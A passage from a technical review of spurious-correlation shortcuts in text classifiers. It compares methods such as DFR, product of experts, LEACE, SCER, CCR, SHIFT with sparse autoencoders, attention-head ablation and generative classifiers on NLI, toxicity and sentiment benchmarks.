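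The negation rule is on the list, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Of the pairs it matches, 53% are contradictions, and it matches 32% of all contradictions. The top-ranked pattern has *always* in the premise and *never* in the hypothesis, but neither classifier was shown to use it. Its statistics imply that it matches about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions, so the ranking can put a very rare pattern first.

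### Editing the feature out

The first check on the classifier needs no edits. It compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts contradiction for entailed and neutral pairs with and without a negation word. All ten rules passed this check on both BERT and RoBERTa, but pairs with negation may also be harder for other reasons.

GPT-4o therefore edits contradictions so that the rule no longer matches but the pair is still a contradiction. The code checks that the rule no longer matches, and Qwen3-32B checks that the pair is still a contradiction by labeling it without seeing the intended label. A feature counts as used if the edits lower the probability of its label by more than 3 points on average and the drop is statistically significant. For negation, editing 421 contradictions lowered the probability BERT gave to contradiction by 7.9 points on average. The three overlap rules had larger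 effects, between 11 and 15 points. BERT used nine of the ten features and RoBERTa used six.

One of the published edits shows how hard it is to remove a single feature. The premise is that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. The original hypothesis uses *neither* to deny this, on the grounds that no one knows the construction style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". This is still a negation, and the negation rule no longer matches only because *cannot* isn't on its list. If many edits are like this, the 7.9-point drop could understate how much BERT relies on negation in general.

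The same edit also deleted *all* from the premise twice and removed three other features from the top ten, so its effect can't be attributed to negation alone. Ravuru and Srivastava treat each measured effect as an upper bound on what the feature contributes by itself.

Edits that change the correct label could also inflate the effects. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, a reviewer found that 49 of 50 toxicity comments kept their label, but only 45 of 50 NLI pairs did. The five failures were borderline, such as softening *never* to *rarely*. If one contradiction in ten became weak enough that the classifier rightly lowered its probability by 50 points, that alone would lower the average by five points. It is somewhat reassuring that the same edits barely changed RoBERTa's predictions for three of the contradiction rules, which shows that they don't automatically lower a classifier's confidence.

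A full run on MNLI costs less than ten dollars in model fees. The researchers also repeated the discovery half with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, for about three dollars. Eight of the ten features it found resembled GPT-4o's.

### Retraining the last layer

Once the shortcuts are known, the least compute-intensive way to remove them is to leave the encoder unchanged. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) presents a version of this called deep feature reweighting (DFR). It trains a classifier with ERM, discards the final layer, and fits a new one on a small dataset in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common.

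In such a dataset, the shortcut from the first section's toy example would agree with the label half the time. The new layer would give the shortcut a weight of zero and keep the genuine cue's weight of 1.73, giving 85% accuracy in every group. This works only if the representation still contains the genuine cue, because a final layer can't recover a cue that a bottleneck has dropped.

The evidence that ordinary training keeps the genuine features comes mainly from images. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photos where the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. Even a network trained without any mismatched backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but background features could override the bird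 features in their predictions.

DFR also raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on text, from 65.9% to 74.7% on MNLI, where the groups combine the label with the presence of negation words, and from 55.6% to 70.1% on CivilComments-WILDS. Average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MNLI and 4.9 points on CivilComments-WILDS.

Kirichenko and colleagues used human group labels on held-out data, while UNMASK builds the groups from its rules. The negation rule splits each of MNLI's three labels into examples that match and examples that don't, which gives six groups. UNMASK cuts the groups to equal size and pools them across all the confirmed rules. It takes these examples from the training set, although Kirichenko and colleagues found that held-out data work significantly better. A variant called DFR-FT also retrains the encoder.

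### Product of experts, erasure and direction penalties

A product of experts (PoE) trains a small bias-only model, which receives only the rules' true-or-false answers, together with the main network, which reads the text. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label, rescales the products to sum to 1, and computes the loss on the result. If the bias-only model already assigns a high probability to the contradiction label for a contradiction example containing *never*, learning the same cue in the main network does little to reduce the loss. At test time, only the main network makes predictions.

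In the toy example, the best combined log-odds are 2.94 times the shortcut plus 1.73 times the genuine cue. A bias-only model that predicts from the shortcut supplies the first term, so the main network has to learn only the second. The main network would then be right 85% of the time at test, up from 10% for ERM. UNMASK also tests a version, PoE-IPW-Group, that gives more weight to examples from rare combinations of label and feature.

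LEACE instead erases a feature from the representation. It finds the directions in which vectors with the feature differ from vectors without it, and projects them out. For a single direction u of length 1, the simplest such projection replaces each vector h with h − (u·h)u. If the feature's direction overlaps with one needed to predict the label, the projection also removes some of the information about the label.

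SCER, introduced by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, leaves the directions in place but discourages the final layer from using them. For each label, it takes the difference between the average representations of texts with and without the shortcut, and averages these differences into a spurious direction Δₛ. Differences between labels, among texts that agree on the shortcut, give a core direction Δ꜀. The loss is

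L_worst + λₛ S − λ꜀ C, with S = (1/m) Σⱼ βⱼ·Δₛ / σⱼ.

L_worst is the loss with extra weight on the groups the classifier does worst on, as in Group DRO. There are m labels, βⱼ contains the final layer's weights for label j, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that label's score across texts. S therefore measures roughly how many standard deviations the shortcut moves the scores, and C does the same for the core direction. S can be negative, so the formula could reward a classifier for reacting to the shortcut in the opposite direction, as IRM's classifier did to Adam Sandler's name.

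In the SCER paper's own tests, with group labels supplied, SCER raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 74.0% on CivilComments and from 66.8% to 76.8% on MNLI. Group DRO, which amounts to SCER without the two direction terms, reached 70.6% and 76.0%, so the direction terms added 3.4 points on CivilComments and 0.8 on MNLI. ReSample, which only changes how often training draws each kind of example, scored 73.3% on CivilComments.

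### Results on HANS and MNLI

Ravuru and Srivastava ran each method with three random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on HANS and average worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, in percent. It leaves out DFR on HANS, where retraining the last layer gave no gain over ERM, and JTT on CivilComments, where BERT makes too few training errors for JTT to work.

| | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments, BERT | CivilComments, RoBERTa |
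|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.4 | 74.5 | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| DFR | – | – | 71.8 | 72.1 |
| DFR-FT | 56.8 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 71.8 |
| PoE | 63.8 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| PoE-IPW-Group | 65.0 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 75.3 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| LEACE | 57.3 | 71.6 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| JTT | 58.2 | 72.5 | – | – |

PoE-IPW-Group did best on HANS, with gains of 12.58 points for BERT and 4.08 for RoBERTa. Its lead over plain PoE is small compared with the standard deviation across BERT runs, which was more than four points.

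After this improvement, BERT still relies heavily on overlap. Its accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 9.5% to 55.5% when the hypothesis only shares words with the premise, from 1.4% to 19.3% when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, and from 5.3% to 34.7% when it is a complete clause of the premise. In the last two cases, the improved accuracy is well below the 50% that guessing would give.

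Some of the gain also has little to do with finding the overlap shortcut. The researchers gave PoE the ten single words most strongly associated with the labels. A list of single words can't express overlap between two sentences, yet BERT reached 60.5% on HANS, about eight points above ERM. With UNMASK's rules, plain PoE reached 63.8%. The word-list result comes from a single run, so the size of the rules' advantage over the word list is uncertain. The word list plausibly helps because discouraging any easy cue makes the network depend more on the rest of the sentence pair.

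LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy by about 15 points on MNLI and more than 17 on SNLI. On HANS, accuracy on the entailed pairs fell to 72%, from nearly 100% under ERM. Premises do share more words with the hypotheses they entail, so erasing every trace of overlap that a linear classifier could use makes entailment harder to recognize. Some of LEACE's gain on the non-entailed pairs comes from the model answering "entailment" less often.

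SCER had the best worst-group accuracy on MNLI for BERT, at 73.9%, compared with 62.1% for ERM and 73.2% for PoE-IPW-Group. The worst group, neutral pairs with negation, has only 87 test pairs, so each pair changes its accuracy by more than a percentage point. SCER did less well on HANS, which makes sense because it received only the negation indicator for NLI.

Retraining only the last layer lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by 3.4 points and its worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%, but hardly changed RoBERTa's scores. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that a new final layer isn't expressive enough to reweight patterns spread over three labels. That may explain why results on HANS didn't improve, since BERT's frozen representation may not encode who did what to whom clearly enough for any final layer to use.

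It doesn't explain the collapse on the negation groups, though, because Kirichenko and colleagues raised BERT's accuracy on essentially the same groups by almost nine points with a frozen encoder. The difference more likely comes from UNMASK's retraining data, which used examples from the training set and groups for nine overlapping rules at once. The procedure was also very unstable when UNMASK tried the regularization that Kirichenko and colleagues had used, with BERT's accuracy on MNLI at 51.5%, 72.1% and 79.7% in the three runs.

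A further test measured how much BERT's output still changed after the edits that removed each feature. DFR reduced the average change by 62% and PoE by 52%, but of the two, only PoE helped on HANS. A smaller change is therefore not good evidence of better robustness. If a classifier's probabilities are all closer to even, they will change less after any edit, including edits to genuine features.

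### Why the ranking reverses on toxic comments

Six of UNMASK's ten rules for CivilComments use identity terms. They cover six of the benchmark's eight identities, all but *male* and *female*. The other four rules detect derogatory terms, interjections, frequent use of *you*, and social issues such as racism and sexism. Both classifiers used all ten when the edits could remove several features at once. When each edit had to remove only one, the interjection rule failed the test for BERT.

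DFR worked best, raising BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84% and RoBERTa's from 55.66% to 72.12%, while both PoE versions gained less than ten points. The BERT result uses nine rules and leaves out the interjection rule, because adding it back lowered accuracy to 70.67%. That difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it's weak evidence that checking each feature's effect improves the removal step.

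Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the reversal to the structure of the shortcuts. Identity terms mostly push comments toward a single label, toxic, and the encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments well, so a new final layer can correct the balance.

ERM's worst group supports a simpler version of this explanation. It consists of toxic comments that mention Christians, so the problem is that BERT misses abuse, not that it flags harmless comments. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, according to counts in Zhou and Zhu (2025), *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*. DFR trains its new layer on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, so that layer will predict "toxic" more often whether or not it ignores identity terms.

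Results with simpler ways of finding features fit this. Groups based on the ten words most associated with toxicity, all of them insults, raised DFR's worst-group accuracy to 64.8%. Passing such word candidates through UNMASK's statistical tests raised it to 68.2%. Each method gained more than nine points, compared with 12.9 for UNMASK's own rules, although the first used no rules about identity and the second probably used few. A run that balanced only the labels would show how much of DFR's gain depends on spurious features, but Ravuru and Srivastava don't report one.

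### How PoE trades false positives for false negatives

With PoE, UNMASK's rules reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.0%, compared with 69.3% for the list of insults. Compared with the average of three simpler ways to find features, UNMASK's rules made PoE more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, but less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by up to 5.9 points.

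This follows from how PoE works. Zhou and Zhu's counts imply that 16% of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 8% of the others, so the odds of toxicity are 2.3 times as high when a comment mentions an identity. Suppose the bias-only model's only input is whether a comment mentions an identity. It supplies this factor during training, so the main network doesn't learn it. When the main network is used alone, the odds of toxicity it gives such a comment are 2.3 times lower than ERM's, and a comment that ERM would rate 60% likely to be toxic drops to about 40%. The comment is then classified as non-toxic, which fixes ERM's mistake if it is harmless but is a new mistake if it is abusive.

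The worst-group score reflects only the second kind of change, because the worst groups are toxic ones. Averaged over all 16 groups, PoE was about equally accurate with UNMASK's rules (77.6%) and with the insults (78.1%). Which version is better depends on whether it is worse for a moderator to remove a harmless comment about Muslims or to leave up an attack on them.

### Sentiment as a control

Words like *excellent* are strongly associated with positive reviews and are part of what makes the label correct. Ravuru and Srivastava used sentiment classification to check whether UNMASK would wrongly report them as shortcuts. The statistical stage selected ten features each for SST-2 and IMDB, with average odds ratios of about five. Nearly all of these features were lists of sentiment words. Five of the SST-2 features and eight of the IMDB features had enough examples to test with edits.

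BERT relied on none of them. Removing a feature while preserving the review's sentiment changed the probability of its label by an average of 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. BERT may still respond to *excellent*, because an edited review has to remain positive and so usually contains other words of praise, which BERT evidently recognizes too. One word also matters little in IMDB reviews, which average 231 words, but length can't explain the result for SST-2, where sentences average 19.

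The researchers then tried to remove the eight IMDB features anyway, in a single run.

| Accuracy (%) | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 92.1 | 87.8 | 91.4 | 79.0 |
| DFR | 91.9 | 89.0 | 90.7 | 75.3 |
| SCER | 92.0 | 87.6 | 91.8 | 80.1 |
| LEACE | 72.2 | 84.2 | 79.9 | 62.8 |

DFR and SCER each gained about a point on one OOD dataset, but there was no consistent benefit. LEACE lost 20 points on IMDB because the directions it erased carry sentiment. A removal method cannot check whether its target is a genuine feature, so mistaking one for a shortcut during discovery can greatly reduce performance.

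The toxicity results cast doubt on whether the editing test can prevent such mistakes in general. On CivilComments, derogatory terms such as *idiot* and *stupid* had the largest effect. Removing them, together with any other listed features in the comment, lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points in one run. Insults help make a comment toxic, just as *excellent* helps make a review positive, yet UNMASK confirmed them as a shortcut. The test measures whether a classifier depends on particular words, but a person still has to judge whether it should.

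Requiring every feature to be a line of code also limits what UNMASK can find. The format allows counts and length thresholds, so the same discovery stage found long answers and bullet points in preference data. But Ravuru and Srivastava note that the format can't express shortcuts of topic, style or meaning, or artifacts such as an imbalance between labels. The researchers kept the edited texts out of training because an editing model can't hold everything else in a text fixed, and because edited data can introduce new artifacts.

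### CCR: selecting features without naming them

Readers can easily spot a review rewritten in the style of Shakespeare, but it is hard to write a rule that detects the style. Zhou and Zhu's method, CCR (causally calibrated robust classifier), works on the representation instead, so it doesn't need a description of the shortcut.

CCR first trains BERT with an added layer of 128 or 150 features and a penalty on the correlations between them, so that genuine and spurious information will tend to end up in different features. It then retrains only the final layer, with two changes.

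The first change is a term based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency, the chance that the classifier would give the correct label with a feature and a wrong one without it. If p is the probability of the correct label with all features and p₋ⱼ the probability after setting feature j to zero, this chance is at least

max(0, p − p₋ⱼ).

(The printed formula subtracts the probability of a wrong label in the second case. This is presumably a misprint, since Judea Pearl's original bound requires the probability of the correct label.) CCR rewards high values of this bound by summing its logarithm over all features.

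It's hard to see how this would favor genuine features. The probabilities come from the classifier itself, so a feature it already relies on looks necessary. In the toy example, when both cues point to the correct label, removing the shortcut lowers ERM's confidence from 99% to 85%, while removing the genuine cue lowers it only to 95%. A sum of logarithms also falls steeply when any feature has almost no effect, which encourages the classifier to depend a little on every feature rather than select a few.

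The second change is more promising. CCR splits each class into the training examples that the first-stage classifier got right and those it got wrong, then divides each example's loss by its group's share of the data. If 5% of a class was misclassified, each of those examples counts 19 times as much as a correctly classified one. JTT does something similar. In the toy example, ERM misclassifies exactly the texts where the shortcut is wrong, so reweighting makes the shortcut useless and leaves the genuine cue at 85%. In real data, the errors also include mislabeled and difficult texts, which get the same extra weight.

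Zhou and Zhu compared CCR with ERM, JTT and AFR, which retrains the last layer with more weight on examples the classifier does poorly on. Two of the datasets have planted shortcuts. In one, low-rated Yelp reviews tend to imitate Hemingway and high-rated ones Shakespeare. In the other, beer reviews pair a comment on palate, which determines the label, with a comment on appearance or aroma that correlates with the label. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

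| | ERM | JTT | AFR | CCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 69.3 | 68.7 | 70.7 |
| MNLI | 67.9 | 72.6 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Yelp, author style | 85.0 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| Beer, other aspects | 90.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 93.0 |

CCR scored highest on all four, but by no more than three points, and each of its scores comes from a single run. For CivilComments and MNLI, the other methods' scores come from an earlier paper. The planted shortcuts weren't very harmful, since ERM already scored at least 85% in the worst group.

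The ablation on the Yelp reviews suggests that all three components contribute to the gain. Separating the features raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 1.6 points, the necessity term by 0.8 and the reweighting by 0.7, while all three together raised it by 3.7. Replacing CCR's weights with AFR's gave a slightly higher score. Training doesn't require group labels, but finding the weight of the necessity term that maximizes worst-group accuracy does. That weight varied from 0.1 to 3 across datasets, and on Yelp Zhou and Zhu used 3, the value at which worst-group accuracy peaked.

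### Comparing worst-group scores across papers

DFR, SCER and CCR all have results with BERT on both MNLI and CivilComments. The next table shows each method's worst-group accuracy (%) on CivilComments and where it got its groups.

| | Source of groups | ERM | With method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, Kirichenko and colleagues | Human labels | 55.6 | 70.1 | +14.5 |
| DFR, Ravuru and Srivastava | UNMASK's rules | 59.0 | 71.8 | +12.9 |
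| SCER, Park, Kim and colleagues | Supplied labels | 63.7 | 74.0 | +10.3 |
| SCER, Ravuru and Srivastava | UNMASK's rules | 59.0 | 67.1 | +8.1 |
| CCR, Zhou and Zhu | First-stage errors | 57.4 | 70.7 | +13.3 |

SCER has the highest final score but a smaller gain than DFR or CCR, because its ERM baseline is much stronger. The baselines differ by eight points, twice the gap between the highest score for SCER and the lowest for DFR, although all are BERT with ordinary training. Ravuru and Srivastava say their rules match DFR with human labels, which is true of the final score, but their classifier started 3.4 points higher.

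SCER's two results differ partly because UNMASK gave it a much cruder signal. For CivilComments, UNMASK merged all ten rules into one indicator that is true if any rule matches, so a comment with an insult and a comment about Muslims fall into the same group.

CCR's score may not measure the same thing as the scores from Kirichenko and colleagues and UNMASK. Zhou and Zhu list four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions any identity, while the other two papers score the usual sixteen. If CCR's 70.7% is the lowest accuracy among four groups, better accuracy on toxic comments about other identities could hide poor accuracy on toxic comments about Christians.

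## Finding and switching off shortcut components inside a classifier

Most of the removal methods described so far need some training examples on which the shortcut fails, or environments in which its reliability varies. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, the data contain neither. Group balancing then has empty groups, and IRM has no variation between environments to use. An alternative is to find the components of the trained classifier that carry the shortcut and switch them off.

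Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on Bias in Bios. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so predicting gender worked exactly as well as predicting profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a frozen language model with 70 million parameters. After ordinary training, its accuracy was 61.9% on the test set and 24.4% on its worst group.

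### Splitting a vector into readable features

The individual numbers in a network's internal vectors are hard to interpret, because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites such a vector as a sum of more specific pieces. It learns from the language model's vectors alone, without task labels, and splits a vector x into

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

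Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active in x. The term b is constant, and ε(x) is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes ε small but also penalizes the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as x has dimensions. The average number active at once ranged from 3 to 215, depending on the layer.

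Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training texts would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature most, and at the words it makes the language model more likely to predict. The person decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
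3. Set the irrelevant features to zero and leave everything else alone, including ε.
4. If desired, retrain the linear layer on the same training data.

The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They removed one feature because it responded to female-related words in women's biographies and promoted words such as *husband* and *née*, and they kept a different one because it responded to *nurse* and *RN*.

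The table gives test-set accuracy in percent. The gender column scores the same predictions as if gender were the correct label, so 50 is ideal.

| | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons, chosen with balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
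| 55 SAE features, chosen with balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The first two columns together imply that the original classifier was right on 99% of male professors and female nurses, but only 24.5% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, the figures were 95% and 91%. This is a strong result because the shortcut predicted every training label.

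The concept bottleneck also relies on human knowledge, because its linear layer receives only the text's similarity to 20 hand-picked words, such as *hospital* and *tenure*. The two rows with 55 components use balanced data to find the ones that contribute most to predicting gender. Choosing SAE features this way did no better on average than having a person choose them, and it did 13 points worse on the worst group.

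Marks and colleagues conclude that SHIFT needs SAE features rather than neurons. Their comparison removed 55 of each, which isn't quite fair because a behavior can be spread over many more neurons than features. In the 2025 version of the paper, they report that about 100 SAE components account for most of Pythia's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while around 1,500 neurons account for half. For the larger Gemma-2-2B, the numbers are 500 and 50,000. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons can give sparse circuits too. But SHIFT also needs components that a person can understand. Human raters gave the SAE features from the biography task an average interpretability score of 81.5 out of 100, and the neurons 36.0.

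### What a person adds to the data

In the training set, the labels "woman" and "nurse" apply to the same biographies. If LEACE were fitted to gender labels from them, it would erase profession too. *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* describes the general problem as telling apart classifiers that behave identically on all the available data. No training loss on that data can distinguish them, because they all get the same loss.

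A person can recognize a shortcut feature because people know things about the task that aren't in the training set. For example, they know that being a husband doesn't make someone a professor, even if every husband in the data is one. With SHIFT, people can judge features by reading ordinary sentences, whereas CSIB relied on their judgments of artificially altered examples.

Those sentences came from the Pile, a large collection of general text that Marks and colleagues also used to train the autoencoders. They stress that they used no additional labels. But the Pile presumably includes plenty of text about male nurses and female professors, which probably helps the autoencoders learn separate features for gender and profession.

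If two properties always occurred together in the autoencoder's own training text, merging them into one feature would lower the penalty. Suppose their directions are perpendicular and their strengths are 3 and 4. Two separate features would add 7 to the penalty, but a single feature in the combined direction would add √(3² + 4²) = 5. A person would then have to keep or remove both properties together.

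### A short list of words does as well

*SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 post that replicates part of the experiment, argues that the biography task is too easy to validate the method. Of the 55 features, ten come from the embedding layer, before the network combines words with their context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result for all 55. Removing the other 45 instead gave 84% and 58.5%. Most of SHIFT's benefit for the worst group therefore came from features of individual words.

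The post then tried the much simpler method of deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a linear layer on the remaining text. This reached 93.7%, with 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. However, it used an earlier layer of Pythia than SHIFT did, and at SHIFT's layer it reached only 86.5%. If that earlier layer was chosen using test results, the comparison is biased toward deletion. Deletion still reached 92.7% in one run with another model's word embeddings, which contain no context.

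Deleting such words didn't close the gender gaps in De-Arteaga and colleagues' full dataset. But nurses and professors are probably an easy case, because their biographies contain many other words that indicate the profession.

A commenter replying to the post accepts that word deletion matches SHIFT on this task, but worries that SHIFT may work only where deleting words would, and calls the evidence that it works more generally very weak. One advantage of SHIFT is that reading the features can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, while deletion requires a list of words to remove. According to the post, follow-up studies on more complex datasets had promising results, but their settings were still fairly artificial.

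*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is the better tool for problems that are easy to detect from a model's behavior. If so, SHIFT should be most useful against a shortcut that can't be detected with the available data or captured by a word list, such as a writing style. The shortcut in the biography experiment can't be detected with the available data, but a word list can capture it.

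### Whether gender can be recovered

Setting 55 features to zero could leave traces of gender in features that the search missed or in ε, which accounts for roughly 1% to 15% of the variance in the vectors. The linear layer could have picked up such traces during retraining, because gender still predicted every training label. It apparently didn't, since the gender score fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%.

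This is only a partial test, because profession also predicted every label. After the edit, profession was probably the easier cue, so the linear layer could fit the labels without relying much on whatever gender information remained. A stricter test would train a new classifier to predict gender from the edited vectors, but Marks and colleagues don't report one.

A classifier can be robust to a spurious property that is still in its representation, as long as it doesn't use that property. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed SAE features from the language model Gemma-2-9B. When they chose features by their effect on the output, the model showed less racial and gender stereotyping about professions but could still recognize the demographics associated with names. The risk of leaving the information in place is that later training on biased data could teach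 the model to use it again.

### Actors' names in film reviews

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) switched off larger components called attention heads, which move information between word positions. They built ActorCorr, the actor-name dataset on which Grunenwald and colleagues later tested IRM. To make it, they used an automatic tagger to find actors' names in IMDB reviews, cut each review to two sentences, and put a "good" actor's name into some of the positive training reviews and a "bad" actor's name into some of the negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews.

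GPT-2 learned the shortcut from very few examples. With names inserted in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews, a misleading name lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 54.3% on positive reviews and from 69.9% to 33.4% on negative ones, averaged over four classifiers with different actors. At 1%, the classifiers misclassified almost every review with a misleading name. Accuracy still fell by about 4 points when each name appeared in only 0.1% of the reviews and matched the label 80% of the time.

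Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find the components responsible for the shortcut. They first ran the classifier on a positive review containing the bad actor's name, then on the same review with a random name. They then reran the original review, but replaced one component's output with its output from the random-name version. If this changed the gap between the two label scores a lot, that component was carrying the effect of the name.

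In 200 such reviews, the most important component was head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2), followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. These heads are in the last two of GPT-2's 12 layers, which are numbered from 0. A second round of patching showed that they depend mainly on the feed-forward part of the first layer. The researchers interpret this to mean that early layers look up information about the actor, and the late heads use it to push the prediction toward one label, regardless of the rest of the review.

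They checked this by copying the activations along that path from the bad-actor version into the random-name version. This reproduced 57% of the name's harm on positive reviews and 69% of its help on negative ones, so a substantial part of the effect comes through other paths.

### Switching the heads off

The next table gives accuracy in percent before and after Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads they had identified.

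| | Good actor | Original name | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 97.7 → 89.4 | 82.5 → 82.2 | 62.9 → 81.4 |
| Negative reviews | 31.6 → 61.8 | 72.5 → 73.1 | 88.7 → 74.8 |

The average harm from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6, while accuracy on unchanged reviews stayed about the same. IRM reduced the harm by a similar amount on this dataset but lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews by about four points. However, the IRM experiment used a different network and more frequent names.

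The average of 6 points combines very different results for the two actors. The bad actor's name now lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than a point, but the good actor's name still lowered it on negative reviews by 11.3 points, possibly because the main search for heads used only the bad actor's name. In another classifier, the three most important heads for Adam Sandler's name in positive reviews were all different from the three for Morgan Freeman's name in negative reviews. The important heads also varied between classifiers, so a developer would need to repeat the search after training a new one.

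Eshuijs and colleagues warn that later heads can compensate for ones that are switched off. They didn't retrain the edited classifier, so it's unclear whether further training would bring the shortcut back. They also didn't compare their method with simply replacing every actor's name with a placeholder, which their tagger could have done.

Path patching can only test a shortcut that someone already suspects, because they have to write a version of the text without it. To help find unknown shortcuts, the researchers developed head-based token attribution, which scores each word by how strongly the influential heads attend to it and how far it pushes those heads toward a label. In a review that ended with "Rating: 4/10," the *10* got the highest score, while LIME gave the rating little weight.

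This approach isolates a shortcut better when the shortcut appears often in training. When the actors' names were common, a few components carried most of their effect. The effect was spread over more components as the names became rarer, and at the lowest frequencies even the most important head responded to the actor's name much as it did to a random name. Switching off heads is therefore most promising against frequent, strong shortcuts.

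## Prompted language models, generative classifiers and reward models

Most of the classifiers in earlier sections are small encoders fine-tuned on a single labeled dataset. Large language models can classify text from instructions alone, and fine-tuned versions score chatbots' answers. Either might rely on shortcuts less than BERT does, because it is larger or learns the task differently.

### Prompted language models

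A prompted model gets a task description, and perhaps a few worked examples, instead of thousands of labeled texts. Without examples, it can't learn the habits of one dataset's annotators unless that dataset was in its pretraining text. It may still have learned associations in pretraining, such as the one between identity terms and abuse.

Worked examples in a prompt can also reintroduce a dataset's shortcut. If a prompt contains eight random examples from the toy training data in the first section, the shortcut matches all eight labels in 66% of prompts, while the genuine cue does so in only 27%. The examples alone would often fit the shortcut better than the genuine cue, though a model that can follow the instructions may not use the shortcut.

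Ordinary accuracy doesn't show which cue a model uses. In Feng and colleagues' sentiment experiments, GPT-3.5 Turbo did better in new domains than plain BART, but those tests didn't isolate a shortcut. To choose a checker for their edited texts, Ravuru and Srivastava tested six newer models on NLI. They asked each model whether proposed labels were correct for 1,350 pairs from a collection of examples that people often disagree about. Three Gemini models, Claude and Qwen3-32B scored between 79.5% and 81.6%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 66.7%, the same score a model would get by rejecting every label, since two of the three possible labels are always wrong.

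These scores don't measure reliance on shortcuts either, because the researchers didn't compare results between pairs where a cue such as negation helps and pairs where it misleads. The scores are therefore not evidence that the prompted models, or newer ones, share BERT's shortcuts.

### Classifying with a model of the text

An ordinary classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of a label given a text. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the text given the label, and then applies Bayes' rule:

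p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y).

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, build one from a small language model that predicts a text word by word. During training, a special token for the correct label comes before each text, so the model learns how toxic comments and harmless comments are each likely to continue. To classify a new comment, they run the model once with each label token and add up

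log p(x|y) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y).

The label that makes the comment more probable wins.

Generative training changes what the model has to learn. Suppose a shortcut makes an ordinary classifier 99% confident in the correct label of a comment. The loss on that comment is only 0.01, so training on it has almost no further effect, even if the classifier has learned nothing about the comment's meaning. A generative model still has to predict all the other words in the comment, and the shortcut helps with few of them.

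Li and colleagues checked this by measuring gradients on CivilComments, treating toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. In the ordinary classifier, the gradient from majority examples quickly vanished. The gradient from minority examples started high but eventually decayed too. In the generative classifier, the gradients were about the same size for both groups and grew slightly during training.

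### Results on toxic comments

The table gives percent accuracy on CivilComments. The researchers trained all the models from scratch and chose settings by accuracy on data like the training data, balanced between the two labels, without using the worst group.

| | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, encoder | 90.6 | 53.3 |
| JTT, encoder | 89.2 | 55.6 |
| Label-balanced training, encoder | 90.1 | 58.1 |
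| Generative classifier | 79.8 | 61.4 |
| Same network, predicting only the label | 91.4 | 35.7 |
| Same network, predicting the text and then the label | 91.7 | 35.4 |

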